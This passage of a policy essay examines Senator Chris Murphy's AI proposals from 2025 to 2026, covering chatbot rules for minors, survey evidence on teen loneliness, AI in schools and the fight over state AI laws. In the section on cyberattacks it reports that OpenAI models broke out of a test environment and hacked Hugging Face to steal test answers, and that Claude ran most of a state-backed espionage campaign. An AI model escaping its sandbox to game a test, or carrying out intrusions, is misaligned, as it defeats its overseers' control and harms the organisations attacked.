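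The new definition also leaves unclear whether ChatGPT is a companion, because that depends on how courts read "interactions involving emotional disclosures". ChatGPT was the chatbot in one of the best-known lawsuits, which a Californian couple filed against OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had started using it for schoolwork. A broad reading would make nearly every general assistant a companion and bring back the age checks for everyone. If courts read the phrase narrowly, the ban would not cover ChatGPT, although the criminal provisions still would.

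### "Nearly 70 percent of teenagers"

At the bill's launch, Murphy said that "nearly 70 percent of teenagers are turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship", and Hawley said that more than 70% of American children "are now using these AI products". Both quotes appear in a press release from Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. Neither senator named a source, but the most likely one is a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, published in July 2025.

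In that survey, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Neither figure measures how many had replaced friends with AI. A third of users, or about 24% of all teenagers (0.72 × 0.33), had taken a serious matter to an AI instead of a person. Only 6% of users, or about 4% of all teenagers, spent more time with AI companions than with their friends, while 80% of users spent more time with their friends. If this was Murphy's source, he described roughly the share who had ever tried a companion as replacing their friends. That overstates the problem about threefold if one serious conversation counts as replacing friends, and about sixteenfold if replacing them means spending more time with AI companions.

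Later surveys put regular companionship well below 70%. In September 2026 the Christian youth organisation Young Life reported that more than a third of the young people it surveyed in 11 countries had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. That finding is more relevant to Murphy's worry than the number of users.

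### Loneliness and what causes it

Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital published a larger survey in November 2026, of almost 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had an AI companion, but about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) adds that 68% had asked AI for advice and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers also found that digital contact supplements real relationships more often than it displaces them, according to *Исследование* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. That finding concerns online contact generally, so it does not establish whether the same is true of chatbots.

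Murphy would predict the link with loneliness, but it would also appear if companions did no harm. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Or something else, such as depression or a move to a new town, may make people both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. A survey that questions each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can get further by questioning the same people repeatedly. They can then estimate something like

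loneliness(later) = a × loneliness(now) + b × companion use(now) + error,

together with a matching equation that predicts later companion use from loneliness now. If b is positive, people who use companions more go on to become lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The researchers also tracked major life events, and their answer to whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely was "a pretty clear no", according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The newspaper's headline, that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", is too strong even for this design, since an unmeasured cause could still lie behind both. And the participants were adults.

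Experimental results are more mixed. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that talking with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a person, at least briefly. In a four-week trial of 981 adults by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the heaviest users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this result is again a correlation. Companions may well relieve loneliness in the short term without any lasting benefit. Nobody has yet shown in a long experiment with teenagers that companions make them lonelier, but Murphy treats this as known when he says chatbots are "making them more isolated."

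### The hearing on AI in schools

On 16 June 2026 the Senate's education subcommittee held a hearing on AI in schools. Murphy said children had outsourced critical thinking, friendship and even "moral advice" to AI. He did not think anyone could "overhype the damage". He spoke partly as the father of two teenagers. According to his office's transcript, he was especially struck by "cognitive surrender", an idea in the testimony of Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU.

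The term comes from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, and describes people who stop reasoning for themselves and adopt a machine's answer. Shaw and Nave gave adults reasoning problems and a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Users accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time, and their confidence rose by nearly 12%, according to the written testimony of Mote (2026). At the hearing, Mote said that children were at greater risk because their brains were still developing, and half-jokingly proposed "rental car rules, 25 and over". Murphy thought it "a little naive" to suppose that adults were immune. The Wharton experiments support his view, since the people who surrendered were adults.

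Murphy then proposed that experts approve AI tools before teachers get them. He argued that teachers need a licence and that most complicated technologies go through an approval process. The experts would check that a tool was there to supplement teaching and not to drive up usage and revenue. The comparison with other technologies is shaky, because American law requires approval for drugs and aircraft but not for most software. Mote neither endorsed nor rejected the idea. She pointed to a benchmark that her organisation was developing with Arizona State University to measure how AI tools affect learning, and to states such as Delaware and Utah that are creating "sandboxes", limited settings for testing the tools and gathering evidence that teachers can use.

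Her written testimony came closer to Murphy's idea. She wanted every classroom tool to meet at least the lowest of the four tiers of evidence in federal education law. About 40% of purpose-built educational tools meet that standard, but only 2% of general consumer tools do. The lowest tier requires little more than a reasoned case that a product should work.

Mote also told Murphy that learning rises by about 4.5 percentage points when a human alone works with a student, and by 10 when AI supports the human. She gave no source at the hearing, but the figures match a trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi that she cited in writing. The trial involved 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Compared with pupils who got a pre-written hint, those helped by a human tutor were 4.5 points more likely to solve a problem on the next topic, and those helped by Google's AI were 10 points more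 likely. The AI wrote the tutoring messages, and human tutors checked each one before the pupil saw it, whereas Mote had described the AI as supplying diagnostic data and hints. The trial is good evidence for supervised AI tutoring, though it was small and Google was testing its own product.

### What AI does to learning

The best overview is a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in their collection, only 52, about 3%, were strong enough to show cause and effect. AI appeared more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it do their work, though neither use helped consistently.

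Some of the results fit Murphy's warning well. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. One study took advantage of the fact that students could easily paste text problems into ChatGPT but not problems built on graphs. The graph problems therefore serve as a comparison group, and the effect is roughly

(change in text scores) − (change in graph scores)

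from before ChatGPT's release to after it. Students came to spend less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and on supervised tests their performance on text problems fell relative to graph problems. They had apparently let the chatbot do some of the practice.

Other results go against him. American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI, and in some studies the gains lasted from three days to a week. In one of these studies, students who used AI mainly to draft essays produced better ones, but lost the advantage when they had to write alone. That comparison was exploratory, so these students may have already differed from the others.

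Most of this research took place in universities. Only five of the newly added studies of students came from American schools, and none of the 52 papers shows long-term effects. Murphy's claim that AI has already damaged children's critical thinking "at scale" may be right, but these studies can't establish it. The gains from studying with AI are also hard to reconcile with damage too severe to overhype.

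The evidence is more favorable to his approval proposal, especially as he aimed it at tools for teachers. Walker and colleagues report that AI-drafted comments helped teachers give more and better feedback, but that a teaching-support chatbot lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers. Without a trial, a school could hardly tell which kind of product it was buying. Asking students would not help much either, because they often report a better experience with AI even when they have learned no more.

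For approval to be meaningful, experts would need to approve each tool for a particular age and use, and review it again when the developer changed the underlying model. Mote's testimony describes an AI tutoring programme in Duval County, Florida, that made second-graders 28 percentage points more likely to reach the standard in English but had no effect on older pupils who received the same amount of tutoring. Experts would also have more success measuring what students can do without a tool than judging whether its maker has good motives, the test Murphy suggested. By Mote's figures, 86% of students already use generative AI in their schoolwork, often through consumer chatbots that schools did not choose and that approval of classroom tools would not cover.

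## June 2025 to December 2026: state AI laws and federal regulation

While Murphy was writing about jobs and China in June 2025, Congress came close to stopping the states from regulating AI. In May the House had passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, changed the moratorium so that states that kept regulating AI would lose federal funds. It was unclear how much they would lose. Insurance Journal (2025) described the condition as covering only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it held $42 billion in broadband grants hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

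Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress opposed the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a weaker version and then dropped the deal. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Murphy voted for the amendment, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

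Cruz, who had written the provision, also voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who wanted preemption had little reason to keep supporting a provision that was going to fail, so the tally overstates how many of them had given up on preemption.

### The cyberattack and LeCun's reply

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that hackers very probably working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Hashim writes in *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign and that four intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stopped it. Murphy responded the same day in a post quoted by Common Dreams. "Guys wake the f up," he wrote, adding that AI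 would "destroy us" sooner than people think unless regulating it became "a national priority tomorrow".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", in which an industry, or some firms in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. The Stack reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". He meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta had released some of the best-known ones, so LeCun was not neutral either.

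Many security researchers also doubted the study, complaining that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces outsiders would need to check its account or look for the same intruders on their own networks. The complaint was fair, and the account still rests mostly on Anthropic's word. Others doubted that AI was capable of such an attack. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can".

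Events in 2026 have made such doubts harder to defend. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Platformer called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

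Criminals and spies have changed their habits more gradually. In May the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI. In September the group documented more self-directed attacks but no single dramatic leap, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the fear of autonomous attacks understandable but "misplaced", arguing that the urgent problem is that AI speeds up familiar ones. On this evidence Murphy was right that the danger was growing and deserved Congress's attention, but nothing in 2026 came close to destroying the country.

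### Was Murphy being used?

Regulatory capture is plausible because the cost of complying with a rule does not rise in proportion to a company's sales. If testing a model cost $5 million, Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion by August 2026, would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. A regulator who worries about misuse will probably also be stricter with open-weight developers, since they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

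In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two closed laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and would benefit from closer government scrutiny of those models. Days later, OpenAI and more than 200 other companies signed an open letter defending such models. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier laboratory to refuse.

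Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban. In Anthropic's published statement, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He conceded that banning Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. In August he added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a revenue threshold (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

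Such exemptions address most of the objection about start-ups, but they are much less help to a large company that wants to give away a frontier model, which is the case LeCun cared about. Anthropic may sincerely fear misuse and also gain from rules against it, and its public statements are not enough to determine which motive matters more to it.

LeCun had accused Murphy of being fooled, not of being friendly to Anthropic, so it is a weak defence that Murphy's June essay named the company among those that care only about profit. Five months after that essay, he took Anthropic's account at face value on the day it appeared. A better defence is that he had asked for nothing that would obviously help Anthropic. His post proposed no specific rule and did not mention open-weight models. The hackers had used Claude, a closed model that Anthropic itself was monitoring, so the obvious lesson was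 to regulate companies like Anthropic.

### An executive order and a bill to undo it

Trump revived the threat to state funds a month later, in an executive order of December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state law, because that requires an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by Congress. The order instead puts pressure on states. It tells the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and directs agencies to look for grants they can withhold from the states concerned. It also sets up a Justice Department team to challenge such laws in court.

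The threat can work even if the government never withholds any money, because a legislature that needs broadband grants may drop a bill rather than risk losing them. A poor rural state has more to fear than California. States can challenge the conditions in court, since Congress controls federal spending and agencies may attach only the conditions it has allowed, but a lawsuit takes time and the outcome is uncertain.

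On 1 April 2026, Murphy joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in announcing the GUARDRAILS Act (Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards). It would repeal the order and block it from taking effect, so states would not lose federal money for regulating AI. Four more Democratic senators co-sponsored the bill, and five House Democrats introduced a companion. The White House had renewed its call for preemption the week before. In his office's announcement, Murphy said that Trump cared only about the profits of "his billionaire buddies" and that states must be able to protect families from a technology that could destroy jobs, addict children, raise utility bills and deepen loneliness.

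The bill does less than that list suggests. It would preserve whatever laws the states have passed, but it contains no rules about chatbots or electricity prices, and state governments have few ways to prevent mass unemployment. A later Congress could still override the state laws, because no Congress can bind the next one.

### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies while China's race ahead. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", a lesson he draws from earlier digital technologies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he argues that a federal framework will help only if it overrides state law. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who says she is "normally a states' rights girl", told Raw Story that AI is interstate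 commerce and so should be regulated by the federal government (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

Counting state AI laws exaggerates the cost of complying with them. Massachusetts legislators have considered two versions of a bill on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Anthropic endorsed the version that would require independent tests every six months, and OpenAI endorsed the one that would not. If the stricter version passed and ten other states required a yearly test, a company could satisfy all of them by testing every six months. It would need a different model for each state only if the laws contradicted one another.

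A better argument for preemption concerns democracy more than cost. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, and a voter in Texas has no say in what Massachusetts decides. This argument is strong for safety tests on frontier models but weak for state laws on how local schools or employers use AI, since a school in Utah can follow Utah's rule without affecting anyone in Ohio.

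One argument for state AI laws is that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Raw Story counted 38 states that had passed AI measures by the spring of 2026. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, pointed out that Congress has not passed a law on privacy or social media either. If Congress overrides the state laws and then fails to agree on a replacement, Americans could go years without either. States can also test a rule on a smaller scale and fix it. Utah, Colorado, California and New York have all softened some of their requirements, but Raw Story attributes this to pressure from Silicon Valley, so it may not show that they learned from experience.

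Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer warned in the journal Lawfare that "parochial" state rules could undermine American innovation. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply on the New York State Senate's website, accuses them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and understating the costs of having none.

The effect of a federal AI law on the states depends partly on whether it lets them pass stricter rules. The GUARD Act, the chatbot bill that Murphy co-sponsors, would let them. Warner would accept preemption in the long run, "but only if you've got strong guardrails". Schatz left room for a similar bargain when he said that states should not be penalised "in the meantime" while Congress works out its own law. Murphy does not appear to have said what he would accept in exchange for overriding the states.

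### Munich

On 13 February 2026, between the executive order and the GUARDRAILS Act, Murphy sat on a panel about the AI race at the Munich Security Conference with academics, European officials and a Google executive. He said that countries should work "together or separately" on regulation that would keep job losses from coming too fast. The extracts released by his office do not specify how countries would cooperate, such as through a treaty, inspection system or international agency.

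Murphy was more specific about power, saying Americans were frightened that a handful of companies would control these systems and that "one person could wake up one day" and change people's lives by altering the code. Advocates of open-weight models make nearly the same argument, since no single company can control who uses a model that anyone can download. Murphy and LeCun are closer on this point than their November exchange suggests.

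Murphy called his two first steps, watermarks and keeping children off chatbots, "very easy". Watermarks are harder than that. In one method for text, the software secretly sorts words into two equal lists as it writes and slightly favours one of them. A detector that knows the lists counts how many of the T words in a passage come from the favoured list, g, and computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

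A human writer should use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage. If the passage has 130, the z-score is about 4.2, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. But rephrasing the passage with another program can remove much of the signal, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the watermark off. A watermark rule would treat companies that run their own chatbots alike, but developers of open-weight models could not guarantee that users would comply.

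In Munich, Murphy blamed the lack of political will on the industry's heavy political spending. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. But the companies were divided. In the month of the Munich panel, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

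### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but they have not agreed on how to regulate AI. Most of their plans involve the dispute over state laws. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for frontier models and override state ones. Many Democrats consider the bill a nonstarter because it would override state rules, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

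In the Senate, Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, spent the autumn negotiating a bill about catastrophic risks. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. The draft would let the government block unsafe models and would legally require developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (a "duty of care"). It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By October the negotiators were still far from a deal.

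Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. She wants the government and independent experts to keep frontier models under "constant oversight". Her framework does not discuss preemption, and Thierer responded that there would be no compromise until she took it seriously. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

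On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader and suggested a select committee on AI to help the Senate keep up with the technology. In the letter, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he also proposes outside evaluation of models and asks colleagues to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. A select committee would need only the Senate's approval. Passing laws will be much harder, because Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, while most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and 67 to override a veto. Trump is unlikely to sign the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal his own order.

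Murphy appears to have taken no public position on any of these plans. His stroke at the start of November may explain his silence about the select committee, but the other plans came out in September and October. His own proposals address little of what these plans cover. He has backed protections for minors, a bill to shield state laws from the White House, watermarks, and expert approval of AI tools for schools. None of these would create a federal regulator for frontier models, require tests before release or make developers pay for the damage their systems do. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, two House sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act, are preparing a bill that goes further, with a federal standards agency and an emergency switch to shut models down.

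The gap is widest on the two dangers Murphy describes in the strongest terms. He has proposed nothing for workers comparable to the public jobs programme, modelled on the New Deal, that Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona published in October. On cyberattacks, the GUARDRAILS Act would help keep state laws such as California's in force, but none of Murphy's proposals would itself have required Anthropic to secure Claude against hackers or OpenAI to keep its models inside their test environment.
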